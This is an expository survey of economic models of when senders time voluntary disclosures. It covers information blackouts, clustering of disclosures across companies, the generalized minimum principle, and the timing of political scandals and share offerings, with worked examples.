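Theorem I, the first of three theorems that state the result in general form, assumes that the sender learns his evidence at the start or never. Any disclosure then comes either immediately or just after the news, and disclosure after the news occurs only if the news is worse than a certain cutoff. Below that cutoff, worse news makes disclosure more likely. Disclosures cluster only if the sender may already hold evidence and has an opportunity to show it before the news. Acharya and colleagues call the second condition surprising, because it means that the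 option to disclose early causes the clustering later.

Theorem II covers senders who learn at random dates. Some of them receive fairly good evidence shortly before the news but hold it back, for reasons explained below. When the news appears, the option to wait for it expires and the threshold for disclosure drops. Immediate disclosure then has some chance of happening whatever the news, but becomes steadily less likely as the news gets better.

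By Theorem III, as the receiver later becomes more certain that the sender is informed, the threshold resumes its fall and the sender continues to disclose evidence. After sufficiently bad news, the rate of disclosure is the same as if the news had been available from the start. Disclosure is slower after good news, and the better the news, the slower it is.

In the example, the silence value after a good verdict is 0.553, but sellers with reports above 0.390 disclosed them before the magazine appeared. The silence value would have to fall to 0.390 before sellers disclosed any report they had withheld until then. After a bad verdict, sellers with reports worth just under 0.133 will disclose them as soon as the threshold falls a little further. Sellers with new reports are also slightly less likely to disclose at once after good news. If a few uninformed sellers got reports immediately after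 the verdict, 65 percent of them would disclose at once if the verdict was good, compared with 67 percent if it was bad.

### The blackout before news with a known date

A seller who keeps quiet about a good report gets low offers until the magazine appears, so waiting an hour costs him less than waiting a month. As the publication date approaches, the cost of waiting shrinks to zero, but his possible gain from a good verdict stays just as large, so sellers hold back better and better reports.

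Suppose that one seller in the example gets his report when a tenth of the first period remains, while buyers' offers stay the same. He discloses only if the report shows that the car is worth more than 0.51, rather than 0.39. With a hundredth of the period left, his threshold is 0.55. It cannot exceed 0.553, because even a good verdict would not raise the offer to a silent seller above that. A seller whose car is worth more than 0.553 therefore discloses even at the last moment.

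If values follow a bell curve, there is no such ceiling, because the news could always be better. The threshold then rises without limit as the date of the news approaches, and voluntary disclosure almost stops. Acharya and colleagues call this an information blackout. The threshold may first fall, as the receiver becomes more suspicious, and then rise as the date gets close. During the blackout, another day of silence hardly lowers the receiver's estimate, because she would not expect even an informed sender to speak.

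If nobody knows when the news will arrive, there is no last hour in which the sender loses almost nothing by waiting. Suppose news arrives at a constant rate γ and the sender discounts the future at a constant rate r. If the informed probability does not change, the weight w in the threshold equation becomes γ/r, so doubling γ has the same effect as doubling the weight on the later period. When the two rates are equal, w is 1 and the early threshold in the example is again 0.390, where it stays until the magazine appears. If the informed probability rises over time, the threshold gradually falls.

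The blackout therefore applies only to scheduled events, such as releases of official statistics and interest-rate decisions. The option value of silence and the rush to disclose after bad news do not depend on a schedule.

### News that may be wrong, and news that keeps coming

In the model so far, everyone knows how closely the news tracks the sender's evidence. Libgober, Michaeli and Wiedman (2023), in *With a Grain of Salt*, studied outside news that may be a rumor or a mistake. With probability q it states the company's true value, and otherwise it is a random number from the same range. They also found that managers hold back more when such news is on its way. In their numerical results with evenly spread values, the threshold for early disclosure rises as the news becomes more likely to be true. In their main model, investors set the price only once, after the news, so early silence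 doesn't hurt the manager before then. When the price could adjust at every date, managers disclosed more than in the main model, but still less than when no news was due.

In their model, managers can also choose to disclose either before or after the news, at different costs. If disclosing early costs more, perhaps because the company has to prepare the announcement in a rush, every informed manager waits for the news. If disclosing late costs more, managers with good values disclose early and the others wait.

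A manager's silence affects how much investors believe outside news. Suppose company values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the manager is informed with probability 0.6 and discloses any value above 0.4, and the news is true with probability 0.4. If the manager stays silent and the news puts the value at 0.39, investors think there is a 51 percent chance the news is true. If the news puts it at 0.41, they think the chance is only 29 percent, because an informed manager would have disclosed that value. Slightly better news can therefore lower the share price. In the same example, a given change in the news moves the price about 1.7 times as much below 0.4 as above it.

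Even the threshold rule may fail when the accuracy of the news is linked to whether the manager is informed. In *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News*, Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer (2024) found that their model of this case has no equilibrium in which managers follow a fixed rule without randomizing.

The news may also come from someone who uncovers the sender's own evidence, such as a financial analyst. Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer (2020), in *The effect of exogenous information on voluntary disclosure and market quality*, showed that the effect on disclosure depends on what the analyst usually finds. If he mostly finds things the manager already knows, informed managers are more likely to be exposed. When nobody has said anything about a company, its manager is therefore more likely to be uninformed, so the silence value rises and managers disclose less. If the analyst mostly finds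 things the manager does not know, managers disclose more. In both cases investors end up better informed overall, because the analyst publishes bad findings as well as good ones.

Finally, Menon (2020), in *Voluntary Disclosures When There Is an Option to Delay Disclosure*, analyzed two periods in which public news arrives repeatedly. An informed manager is more likely to disclose immediately when the public news is good, even though good news raises the threshold. Theorem I predicts the opposite, that bad news speeds up disclosure, but its sender waits for one piece of news and expects no more after it. That prediction thus seems to depend on no more news following. Menon suggests his result may explain why managers issue more earnings forecasts when current earnings are high.

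### What the model predicts for share prices

Economists can rarely observe when a manager learned something, but they have long records of share prices. Acharya and colleagues therefore derived predictions about returns, the percentage changes in those prices. Several concern skewness, which is positive when the extreme returns are mostly on the high side and negative when they are mostly on the low side.

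A company's returns should be positively skewed when there is no public news, as in the garage example, and negatively skewed on the day public news arrives. If the news is good, the company has probably disclosed already, and its price no longer responds. If the news is bad, the company is more likely to still be silent, so its price takes the full effect.

The second prediction depends on how values are distributed. Acharya and colleagues found negative skewness on news days in calculations with bell curves, but the magazine example gives the reverse. Before the verdict, buyers think a silent seller's model has a 64 percent chance of getting a bad verdict, since a seller with a good model would probably have disclosed. A good verdict is therefore more surprising and raises the silent seller's value by 0.245, while a bad verdict lowers it by 0.139 on average, including sellers who then disclose.

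The model also predicts that share prices will follow the market more closely when it falls than when it rises. In the example, a bad verdict changes the offers made to 69 percent of sellers, compared with 39 percent for a good verdict. Acharya and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Ang and Chen, who found that American shares were much more strongly correlated with the market in downturns, especially those of small companies and companies that had recently done badly. The model could explain this if such companies are holding back more bad news or find it easier to hide.

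Volatility, the size of price movements in either direction, should also rise after bad market news, because companies then release what they have been holding back.

Acharya and colleagues checked daily prices on the New York Stock Exchange from 1998 to 2007. Most large movements in individual shares were upward, while most large movements in an index of the same market were downward. They regard this contrast as support for their theory. However, their formal model has only one company, and they only conjecture about what happens when several companies all choose their timing, so they have not proved their claims about a whole market.

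### Other explanations of the same patterns

Volatility tends to rise after prices fall. This is called the leverage effect, after an explanation Fischer Black proposed in 1976. When a company's shares lose value, its debt grows relative to its equity, which makes the shares riskier. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Hasanhodzic and Lo (2019) found the same effect in data from 1973 to 2017 on companies with no debt.

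Volatility feedback is another possible explanation for the negative skew in market index returns. If investors expect larger price movements, they demand a higher return for holding shares, and prices must fall to provide it. But Acharya and colleagues point out that this would also make returns on individual shares negatively skewed, though less so, when in fact they are positively skewed.

*Skewness in Stock Returns* (Albuquerque, 2010) can explain both facts without assuming that anyone hides anything. Around scheduled announcements, a company's shares are briefly more volatile and earn higher average returns, which gives them positive skewness. Companies announce on different dates, so in any week some shares are volatile while others have low expected returns. This mismatch can make the return on a portfolio of these shares negatively skewed. In American data from 1973 to 2009, Albuquerque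 found that companies' average skewness was positive in every half-year except the second half of 1987, and higher than the market's 96 percent of the time. He then grouped companies by the week of their earnings announcements and found that a portfolio's skewness fell as he added companies from more distant weeks, as his theory predicts.

In *Revealing Downturns* (2018), Schmalz and Zhuk argued that investors learn more about a company from its earnings in a downturn than in a boom. Strong earnings in a boom are ambiguous, because the company may be good or may just be heavily exposed to the economy, which investors dislike. In a recession, strong earnings suggest both that the company is good and that its exposure is low, while weak earnings suggest the opposite. Investors should therefore react more to earnings news in downturns, and Schmalz and Zhuk found reactions up to 70 percent stronger.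 They describe their theory as complementary to that of Acharya and colleagues, since they take the release of news as given and explain only the response to it. Both mechanisms raise volatility in a downturn, so it is hard to tell from price data alone how much each contributes.

In Libgober and colleagues' model, skeptical investors would also react more strongly to bad outside news than to good, even if the manager could disclose only before the news or only after it. Other economists have attributed the stronger reaction to bad news to the bursting of bubbles and to limits on short selling, which keep pessimistic investors out of the market until prices start to fall.

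Announcement dates are more direct evidence of strategic timing than prices are, but they too have competing explanations. Kasznik and Kremer reported in an unpublished draft, *The Strategic Timing of Management Earnings Forecasts* (2014), that bad-news forecasts, but not good-news ones, cluster on days of scheduled economic releases. They suggested that managers want to obscure why the share price fell, to protect themselves from lawsuits, or hope that investors will be distracted. A manager with either motive might choose such a day before he knows what the release will contain, whereas in the model of Acharya and colleagues he waits to see the news and is more likely to disclose if it is bad.

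Some companies may even delay for the benefit of their investors. The Fuqua School of Business's *Why Firms Schedule Earnings After Fed Meetings* describes research by Xu Jiang and three co-authors on companies that postpone earnings announcements until just after the Federal Reserve's interest-rate meetings. Analysts can then use what the Federal Reserve reveals about the economy, which makes their forecasts more accurate. Jiang advises companies that delay for this reason to tell investors why.

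## Several senders with related information

The outside news that a sender waits for is often another sender's disclosure. Other owners may be selling the same model of car, and their reports affect what buyers will pay for any car of that model. If buyers can watch enough of these sellers, the magazine adds little, and each seller watches the other sellers instead.

A magazine publishes on its own schedule, but another seller may be holding back his report because, like the first, he hopes somebody else will disclose good news.

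### When each sender waits for the other

Acharya and colleagues sketched the case of two companies, A and B. Their managers learn at unrelated random dates, but their values are correlated. To A's manager, B's disclosure is outside news with an unknown date, so A's threshold satisfies a condition like the one for the magazine:

A's threshold − A's silence value = average over B's possible values of (rate at which B discloses × A's gain if it does).

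The magazine's arrival rate was fixed, but B's disclosure rate depends on B's threshold, which depends on how often B's manager expects A to disclose, which in turn depends on A's threshold. If the companies are alike, the rate that A's manager expects from B must equal the rate that his own threshold produces. Acharya and colleagues found this two-sided fixed-point problem too hard to compute and left it unsolved. They conjectured that disclosures would still cluster, and that worse news would make clusters more likely.

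If B must disclose, as with a compulsory earnings report, the results for a single sender apply directly. Bad earnings at B then make A more likely to disclose voluntarily.

### Related dates and related contents

Dye and Sridharan (1995), in *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics*, had already offered a different explanation of why disclosures spread through an industry. After Citibank announced how much of its Third World lending was in default, many other large banks did the same. When Chambers Development took a write-off on its waste disposal arrangements, many other waste companies followed. Several insurers disclosed, one after another, what they might owe after hurricanes Hugo and Andrew. Dye and Sridharan thought the managers in these cases wanted to influence investors, not competitors.

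In their model, several companies may have evidence and can disclose it in either of two periods. The companies' chances of having evidence are correlated, but their values are not. Suppose several sellers leave unrelated cars with one mechanic, who either inspects them all on Monday or is ill and inspects none. As soon as one seller shows a report, buyers know every other seller has one too, and unraveling begins. It doesn't matter whether the first report is good or bad, because it contains no information about the quality of the other cars.

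The link can also be looser. Suppose buyers think there is a 75 percent chance that a seller has a report, and raise this to 90 percent when another seller discloses one. The one-shot threshold then drops from 0.33 to 0.24, and sellers with reports between these values disclose them. Buyers grow more suspicious of the remaining sellers with each report they see. If no reports appear, buyers begin to suspect that the mechanic is ill, which helps any seller who is hiding a report.

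Acharya and colleagues assumed the opposite, that values are correlated but the dates on which managers learn them are not. B's disclosure then changes what investors think A is worth, but not the chance that A's manager is informed. As with the magazine's verdict, good news about B lets A's manager wait longer, and bad news may prompt him to disclose.

If announcements cluster because senders learn their information at similar times, good news should cluster as much as bad news, whereas related contents should produce clusters only after bad news. Acharya and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Tse and Tucker, who found that earnings warnings cluster within industries but good news does not. This finding supports related contents as the cause, though many real cases involve both. After a hurricane, for example, all insurers start counting claims at about the same time, and heavy losses at one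 suggest heavy losses at the others.

### A model with two companies

In *The Asset Pricing Implications of Plausible Deniability*, Back, Carlin and Kazempour (2021) solved the problem for two companies. Each manager learns his company's value at a random moment, equally likely to be any point in a fixed period. The two moments are independent of each other and of the companies' values. Those values are correlated, and each follows a bell curve. Each manager wants to maximize his company's share price, added up over the whole period.

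In their numerical example, a company is worth 105 on average, with a standard deviation of 15. It initially trades at 100 because investors dislike risk and the company tends to do badly when the economy does. The figures below use a correlation of 0.5 and treat the period as one calendar year.

Back and colleagues split an informed manager's payoff into two parts. The first is his company's value for the rest of the year, which he would get if he had to disclose immediately. The second is the value of plausible deniability, which he gains by being able to pass for uninformed. This gain is the gap between the price of a silent company and the true value of his own, added up over the time he stays silent. If his company is worth 90 and silence keeps its price at an average of 95 for half a year, he gains 5 × ½ = 2.5.

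He chooses the disclosure date that makes this gain as large as possible. If the price has fallen below his company's value, each further day of silence costs him something, but the other company may still disclose a high value and lift the price of his own. At the disclosure threshold, which Back and colleagues call the boundary, the cost and the expected benefit are equal:

threshold − price of a silent company = rate of helpful disclosures by the other company × average gain from one.

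Suppose neither company has disclosed by mid-March, a fifth of the way through the year. The threshold is then 99.0, and a silent company trades at about 98.0. If a manager's company is worth 99.0, it trades about 1 point too low while he waits, a loss of about 0.02 over one week. The other company has about a 1 percent chance of disclosing something good enough to help him in that week. Such a disclosure would gain him about 1.9 on average, so his expected gain from waiting is also about 0.02.

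To find the threshold, Back and colleagues first worked out which disclosures are worth waiting for. If the other manager has been holding back his evidence, he will disclose it when the falling threshold reaches his company's value. They proved that a disclosure at the threshold never allows the manager who is still silent to wait longer, so he can gain from waiting only if the other manager has just learned that his own company is worth more than the threshold. Managers learn at a rate that does not depend on anybody's strategy, so Back and colleagues could calculate the threshold on each date without knowing the thresholds on other dates.

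A company on its own would have a price and a threshold of about 98.7 in mid-March. With two companies, the price is lower because investors treat the silence of both as bad news about each. Dye and Hughes (2018), in *Equilibrium voluntary disclosures, asset pricing, and information transfers*, also show that one company's silence affects what investors think of others. With two companies, the threshold is at first higher than for a company on its own, because each manager hopes for good news from the other, but it is generally lower later in the year.

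As with public news, the option value of silence disappears if the companies are unrelated or perfectly correlated. Back and colleagues found that between these extremes, the gap between the disclosure threshold and the price rises and then falls as the correlation increases. With a higher correlation, investors can infer more about a silent company from the other's disclosure, but the other company is less likely to be much better than the silent one.

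### Why moderately good news sets off the other company

In this model, voluntary disclosure is never bad news compared with what investors already believe. A manager discloses only if his company is worth at least as much as its price, and his disclosure also raises the price of the company that is still silent. Yet some disclosures make that company disclose sooner.

We can calculate what happens if one company discloses in mid-March, when the silent price is 98.0 and the threshold is 99.0.

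| Value disclosed by one company | Price and threshold of the other company just afterwards | When the other company discloses if it is worth just under 99 and its manager already knows |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 98.3 | At once |
| 109 | 103.4 | Late August |
| 119 | 108.6 | Mid-November |

For example, a manager may know that his company is worth 98.5 but stay silent at a price of 98.0 because the other company might disclose something like 109. If it discloses 99 instead, the news is better than investors expected but worse than he had hoped, and his price rises only to 98.3. He has nobody left to wait for, so he discloses and gets 98.5.

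The other manager's threshold falls after any disclosure between 99.0 and about 100.3, and rises after anything higher. When it falls, both companies may disclose at the same moment, even though their managers learned at unrelated times. This is rare early in the year. After a disclosure of 99 in mid-March, the chance that the other company follows at once is less than 1 percent, because its manager is probably uninformed and would release only a narrow range of values. Most of the clustering in the model consists of shorter delays.

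This result is consistent with the claim that bad public news triggers clusters, because in both cases the news is worse than silent senders had hoped. A magazine's verdict can lower buyers' offers, but a manager who can stay silent will not disclose anything that lowers his own share price, so the most disappointing voluntary disclosure is one that barely raises the price.

Investors may still describe such a cluster as a run of bad news. By the time 90 percent of the year has passed, the threshold for a company on its own has fallen to 86.5. A company that discloses this value has done much worse than investors expected in January, but no worse than they expect by then.

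The successor paper, *American Disclosure Options* (Back, Carlin and colleagues, 2023), also concludes that all disclosures are good news, but that those that are only moderately good cause positively correlated companies to cluster their disclosures. The title refers to American options, which their holder can exercise at any time before they expire. The paper also presents evidence that companies time their earnings announcements strategically, as the model predicts. Earnings announcements fit the theory less obviously than voluntary forecasts do, because investors know that every company will eventually have earnings to report, although they may not know how soon the figures are ready.

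### Silence makes shares look riskier

In the garage example, the freedom to delay did not change the average offer, because buyers cared only about a car's expected value. Investors who dislike risk respond differently. If a company stays silent, they suspect that its value is low, and since company values move with the economy, they also suspect that the economy is weak. They can least afford losses in a weak economy, so they demand a higher expected return for holding the shares.

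In the 2021 paper's one-company example, the expected value starts 5 percent above the price and is about 6.7 percent above it after nine tenths of the year without disclosure. The difference grows faster with two companies, and faster still if they are highly correlated. Share prices are therefore lower on average than they would be if managers had to disclose immediately. Back and colleagues suggest that companies might prefer to commit to prompt disclosure if they could.

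Scheduling an announcement should also raise the share price, since only a manager with something worth disclosing would schedule one. In the example, this rise is considerably larger on average than the rise when investors learn the content. The other company's shares also rise when the announcement is scheduled, but by less.

### More companies, and other reasons to follow or stay silent

Back and colleagues' solution covers only two companies. After the first disclosure, investors must allow for two kinds of evidence that the silent company may be hiding, because its manager faced one threshold before the disclosure and another after it. Every additional company adds another threshold for investors to track. Nobody knows whether the shortcut for finding the threshold works with three or more companies, so the conjecture about a whole industry remains unproved.

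Models without a choice of timing can handle more companies. *Multi-firm voluntary disclosures for correlated operations* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2014) allows any number of companies to disclose evidence about their common operating conditions, but they must all do so on the same reporting date. No company can wait to see what the others disclose, so the model cannot explain how one disclosure leads to another.

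Managers may also copy one another for reasons outside these models. Brown (2005) studied the timing of companies' forecasts of their capital expenditure and found behavior consistent with herding. She considered two explanations, that managers may learn from other companies' decisions to disclose and that they may follow them to protect their reputation with investors. Either could produce a cluster of disclosures even if nobody had been holding back bad news.

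One company's disclosure sometimes makes others disclose less. In *When You Talk, I Remain Silent*, Breuer, Hombach and Mueller found that unregulated companies disclosed less voluntarily when regulated companies had to disclose. The reduction was greater where the regulated companies' disclosures were more informative about the unregulated ones.

The cost of disclosure could explain this. In the earlier example, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a disclosure cost of 0.1, the bottom 20 percent of senders stayed silent. Suppose other companies' reports have narrowed a company's possible values to a range half as wide. A sender's value must still be 0.2 above the bottom of the range before disclosure is worth its cost, so 40 percent now stay silent. If disclosure is expensive, then, related information need not produce clusters.

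In data from 1984 to 2012, Schmalz and Zhuk found that share prices reacted more strongly to earnings in downturns. The reaction was strongest when the market's return for the quarter was about −25 percent, and weaker when the return was even lower. The stronger reaction in downturns could arise even if every company reported on a fixed date, so strong price movements in a downturn do not prove that companies are releasing news together.

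## What the date of a disclosure tells the receiver

Suppose the seller in the garage example shows buyers a report on Friday that he may have had since Monday. The report settles what the car is worth, so buyers have no reason to offer less because of a possible delay. They offer the car's value v on whichever day they see the report.

The date matters only if buyers are still unsure of something after reading the report. In the version of their paper published in 2014, Guttman and colleagues studied a sender who may be hiding a second piece of evidence, and proved that receivers value the same disclosure at least as highly if it comes late, and sometimes more highly. Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin (2018), in *When to Drop a Bombshell*, studied disclosures that take time to check, and found that late ones deserve less trust. (The date also matters if the facts may have changed since the evidence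 was generated, which comes under "When facts change: old evidence, fresh evidence and timestamps".)

### A seller who may have a second report

In the model of Guttman and colleagues, a company manager may learn two signals, each equal to the company's true value plus an unrelated error. In each of two periods, he receives each signal he does not yet have with probability p, regardless of what it would show and whether he has the other. He can disclose or withhold each signal he has, and he can disclose in the second period what he withheld in the first. Investors set the share price at the end of each period, and the manager wants to maximize the sum of the two prices.

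For the car seller, the two signals could be an engine report from one garage and a gearbox report from another, and the two periods Monday and Tuesday. Both reports partly reflect how well the last owner treated the car, so a good engine report leads buyers to expect a good gearbox. If they have seen one report, with a score of x, they offer

price = b · (x + h),

where h is their estimate of the other report's score and b is a constant that depends on how accurate the reports are. If buyers could see which reports the seller had, Tuesday's price would not depend on the day he showed the first one. The date can therefore affect the price only through h, which is what buyers believe about the report they have not seen.

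Buyers who see a single report cannot tell whether the seller has the other one. If only sellers with two reports showed just one, buyers would know that a second existed, and unraveling would force the seller to disclose it. If only sellers with one report did so, buyers would believe there was no other, and a seller with a bad second report would hide it. Both kinds of seller must therefore sometimes show a single report.

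### The generalized minimum principle

The original minimum principle compares different disclosure rules for the same group of senders. To compare early and late disclosure, Guttman and colleagues needed a version that also allows for changes in the group of senders who might be hiding something.

Take any group of uninformed senders and any group of informed ones, whose values need not resemble those of the uninformed. Let the informed disclose whenever their evidence is worth more than the average of those who stay silent. Guttman and colleagues proved three things about that average:

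- It is no higher than the average of both groups combined.
- Adding more informed senders can lower it or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it.
- Adding informed senders who are all worth more than the new average leaves it unchanged, because they all disclose.

For example, suppose six uninformed senders are worth 50 each, and three informed ones are worth 10, 20 and 30. The average of the nine is 40, so all three informed senders prefer to hide. If an informed sender worth 45 joins them, he discloses, and the average of the other nine stays at 40.

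Now suppose the receiver learns that nobody is hiding a 30. The remaining eight silent senders are worth 330 in total, so the average rises to 41.25. The remaining hidden values average 15 instead of 20, but the receiver also thinks a silent sender is less likely to be hiding anything, since two in eight are now hiding evidence instead of three in nine. The average rises because 30, though the best hidden value, was below the average of the whole silent group.

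Informed senders hide only values below the silent group's average, so ruling out any hidden value always raises that average.

Kremer and two co-authors later generalized the principle again, calling their version the "suspicious belief principle", in *Disclosing a Random Walk* (2024).

### Why the late report is worth more

A late disclosure rules out some hidden values in this way. Suppose each report has a one-half chance of reaching the seller on Monday and, if it doesn't arrive then, a one-half chance of arriving on Tuesday. Suppose also that on Monday, a seller with only one report shows it if it scores at least 45, a cutoff assumed to keep the arithmetic short. A seller shows an excellent engine report, and buyers then think the gearbox score is equally likely to be anything from 40 to 100.

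If he shows the engine report on Monday, the gearbox report becomes a one-shot problem with an informed probability of 0.5, and buyers estimate the unseen score at 64.9. By Tuesday evening, he has had two chances to receive the gearbox report, so the informed probability rises to 0.75 and the buyers' estimate falls to 60.

If the seller first shows the engine report on Tuesday, buyers can infer that it arrived that day, because he would have shown such a good report on Monday if he had had it. If he already had the gearbox report on Monday, it was his only report and he chose not to show it, so it scored below 45. Buyers can therefore rule out a gearbox report that arrived on Monday and scored between 45 and 60. A seller who showed his engine report on Monday could still be hiding one.

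| On Tuesday evening | Engine report shown on Monday | Engine report shown on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the seller is hiding a gearbox report | 50% | 35% |
| Average score of the hidden reports | 50 | 48.5 |
| Buyers' estimate of the gearbox score | 60 | 62.5 |

If the seller has no gearbox report, buyers expect a score of 70 in both cases. If the late seller is hiding a report, buyers expect its score to be slightly lower than the early seller's, but he is much less likely to be hiding one, so they offer more for his car. Guttman and colleagues acknowledge that one might expect the reverse, since a manager who discloses early seems less likely to be hiding something.

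The advantage exists only when we compare the two sellers on the same evening. The seller who disclosed on Monday benefited from the 64.9 estimate that day, while the other was still silent. The first seller's estimate then dropped because he had another day when he could have received a bad gearbox report and hidden it.

The date makes no difference if the engine report is mediocre. Suppose the report leads buyers to expect a gearbox score between 20 and 80. On Tuesday evening they then put the unseen score at 40, and sellers hide only gearbox reports that score below 40. Buyers already know that a hidden report scored below 40, so they learn nothing more from knowing that a report held back on Monday scored below 45. This is why the theorem states only that late disclosure is worth at least as much as early disclosure. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2013), in *Online Appendix (a Threshold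 Equilibrium)*, proved that late disclosure is worth strictly more if the disclosed signal is good enough.

The theorem covers every equilibrium, including any in which managers do not follow thresholds. The proof supposes that a late disclosure of x leads to a lower estimate of the second signal, and derives a contradiction:

1. If late disclosure were worse, a manager who had both signals at the start and meant to show only x would show it at once. Anyone who first shows x in the second period therefore did not have both signals in the first.
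2. Take all the managers who might be hiding a second signal after an early disclosure of x, and add some who would already have disclosed theirs. By the third part of the generalized minimum principle, this leaves the estimate unchanged.
3. The enlarged group can include everyone who might be hiding a second signal after a late disclosure. By the second part of the principle, a larger group cannot produce a higher estimate.
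4. The estimate after an early disclosure is therefore no higher than after a late one, which contradicts the starting point.

### Why some managers still disclose early

Even if investors value late disclosures more highly, the low share price of a silent company in the first period stops managers from waiting.

A manager who has only x can gain from waiting in two ways. He may receive a much better second signal and show only that one, so that investors never see x. If he doesn't, he can show x late and benefit from investors' higher estimate of what he has not shown. Silence also had an option value in the magazine example, but there the seller was waiting for outside news, whereas the manager is waiting for his own next signal.

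Managers with the same x gain different amounts from waiting to disclose it. A manager who already has a bad second signal, and will never disclose it, is sure to benefit from disclosing x late. A manager whose second signal is good enough to disclose in the second period gains nothing by holding x back, because investors will have seen both signals by then.

So no single value of x makes them all indifferent. Guttman and colleagues set the first-period threshold at the lowest x that all of these managers are willing to disclose. Some would be willing to disclose a slightly lower x, but they don't because investors would then assume that the second signal was terrible. Since nobody discloses such a value in equilibrium, nothing in the model contradicts this assumption. Other assumptions by investors about such disclosures would support other equilibria.

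The decision about the second signal is simpler once a manager has disclosed x, because investors' estimate of that signal can only fall with time. He discloses it as soon as it is better than they think.

Guttman and colleagues proved that an equilibrium with a first-period threshold exists if p, the chance of receiving each signal in a period, is below 0.77 and companies' true values vary at least as much as the errors in the signals. The result also holds if, instead of the second condition, investors who see a signal exactly at the threshold do not expect the hidden one to be better.

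Guttman and colleagues needed the conditions because a better x makes both disclosure and waiting more attractive, and a threshold works only if the appeal of disclosure grows faster. Their proof requires that a small change in the threshold moves the silence value by less than that change. They found numerically that this holds if the informed probability is below 0.95. After two periods with p at 0.77, the probability that the manager has a given signal is 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.77, or about 0.947, just under that limit. The conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, and in their 2011 draft they wrote that they believed the equilibrium exists much more widely.

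### When disclosure begins a period of scrutiny

Eleven days before the 2016 US presidential election, FBI director James Comey announced that the bureau was reopening its investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails. He wrote that he had heard about the new material only the day before, but his critics believed the FBI had had it for weeks. As in the garage example, voters could not see when the FBI got the material. But they also could not tell what it would prove, and Comey wrote that he did not know how long the FBI would need to find out.

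Gratton and colleagues modeled announcements like this. The sender is an opposition party that may obtain damaging material about a president at a random date during his campaign for reelection. The scandal is real if further investigation will tend to show that he is unfit for office, and fake if it will tend to clear him. The opposition knows which it is, but voters learn only gradually after the release. The opposition wants as many voters as possible to believe on election day that the scandal is real.

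Releasing a scandal early gives investigators more time to check it. This helps a party whose scandal is real, while a party with a fake one would rather release it late. Voters would ignore late scandals if all of them were fake, but some real scandals also come out late, so voters don't ignore them.

In equilibrium, parties release real scandals as soon as they find them, and release fake ones later on average or never. If both kinds followed the same schedule, voters would learn nothing from the date, and parties with fake scandals would hold them back to avoid scrutiny. Voters trust early scandals more, by just enough to offset the greater risk of exposure that a party with a fake scandal takes by releasing it early.

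Gratton and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which voters initially see a 50 percent chance that the president is unfit. Material arrives at an average rate of one item per campaign, so 63 percent of parties receive some before the election. Investigators can expose a fake scandal, at a rate of two per campaign, but can never prove a real one. We can use the paper's formulas to calculate what voters believe at each date.

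| Share of the campaign gone at release | Voters' belief on release that the scandal is real | Chance that a fake is exposed before the vote | Voters' belief on election day if nobody has exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 46% | 100% | More than 66% | 100% |
| 50% | 81% | 63% | 92% |
| 75% | 43% | 39% | 56% |
| 90% | 37% | 18% | 41% |

If no scandal appears, voters end the campaign believing there is a 34 percent chance that the president is unfit. A party with a fake scandal does equally well on average by releasing it at any date after 46 percent of the campaign has passed. For example, a fake released halfway through has a 37 percent chance of surviving, and voters then believe it with 92 percent confidence, so the average belief is again 34 percent. Before the 46 percent point, even complete trust would not make up for the risk, so every scandal released that early is real.

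In this example, 63 percent of the parties that could find a real scandal release one, but only 28 percent of those that could find a fake one do. In the last quarter of the campaign, 62 percent of the scandals released are fake.

A late scandal still hurts the president more than silence would. Three quarters of the way through, voters who have heard nothing put the chance that he is unfit at 35 percent, and a new scandal raises it to 43 percent. An early scandal does much more damage on the day it appears.

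The model also has equilibria in which no party releases anything on certain dates, because voters would assume that any scandal released then was fake. Gratton and colleagues rule these out by making the standard assumption that voters attribute an unexpected release to the kind of party with the most to gain from it. Their main result still holds if the party is unsure what an investigation will find, or if nobody knows the exact date of the election. It can fail if the party likes risk enough. A party that will lose unless voters become almost certain of the president's guilt might release a fake scandal early, hoping that it survives scrutiny.

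### Evidence from scandals and share offerings

Gratton and colleagues tested the prediction on 15 scandals from the first terms of the five presidents from Jimmy Carter to George W. Bush, all of whom ran for reelection. The scandals come from a larger set in Nyhan's *Scandal Potential* (2015), which dates each one by its first mention in the *Washington Post*.

They then searched later newspaper coverage, court decisions and books to classify each scandal as real or fake. They counted a scandal as real if solid evidence of wrongdoing or other damaging conduct emerged against the president, his close family or people he had appointed. They counted it as fake if a libel case succeeded or everyone involved was cleared. One scandal, over loans by the Banca Nazionale del Lavoro, fitted neither description. They treated it as real, but treating it as fake did not change their qualitative results.

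Most of the fake scandals broke in the last three months before the election, while the real ones were scattered over the whole term. If the two kinds had the same timing, a difference at least this strong would arise by chance about 11 percent of the time, which is above the usual 5 percent cutoff for statistical significance. For scandals in the last 60 weeks alone, the figure was 0.3 percent, but that test used only 10 scandals.

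The difference in timing between real and fake scandals is more informative than the late peak itself. If newspapers and parties saved every scandal for the end of a campaign, when voters pay more attention, real scandals would come late too. It is harder to rule out that fake material turns up later than real material, which would make fake scandals come out later even if no party delayed anything. The sample is also very small, and the researchers who proposed the theory classified the scandals.

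Nyhan's own findings are less useful as a test. He found that scandals are more common when voters of the opposing party disapprove strongly of the president, and less common when other news is crowding the agenda. In Gratton and colleagues' model, crowded news has two opposite effects. Journalists find less material, which means fewer scandals, but they also check scandals more slowly, which encourages fake ones. Gratton and colleagues conclude that the first effect must be larger, but they could have concluded that the second was larger if Nyhan had found more scandals during busy weeks.

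Their larger data set covers American companies that first sold shares to the public between 1983 and 2016. A company chooses how long investors have between the announcement of the sale and the first day of trading, and it can justify a short gap by claiming to need money urgently. Companies that expect to do badly should therefore leave less time. Gratton and colleagues compared the gaps chosen by companies that later beat the market with the gaps chosen by those that did not.

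Among 403 companies judged on five-year returns, the weaker ones had left less time, and the data fitted the exact pattern the model predicts. Among 529 companies judged on three-year returns, the gaps again differed clearly between weaker and stronger companies, but a further test rejected the exact pattern. Gratton and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show that weak companies choose short gaps strategically. Such companies may instead run short of money sooner.

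### Why the two models disagree

In both models, receivers draw correct inferences, and neither includes a penalty for delay. They differ in what remains uncertain after the disclosure.

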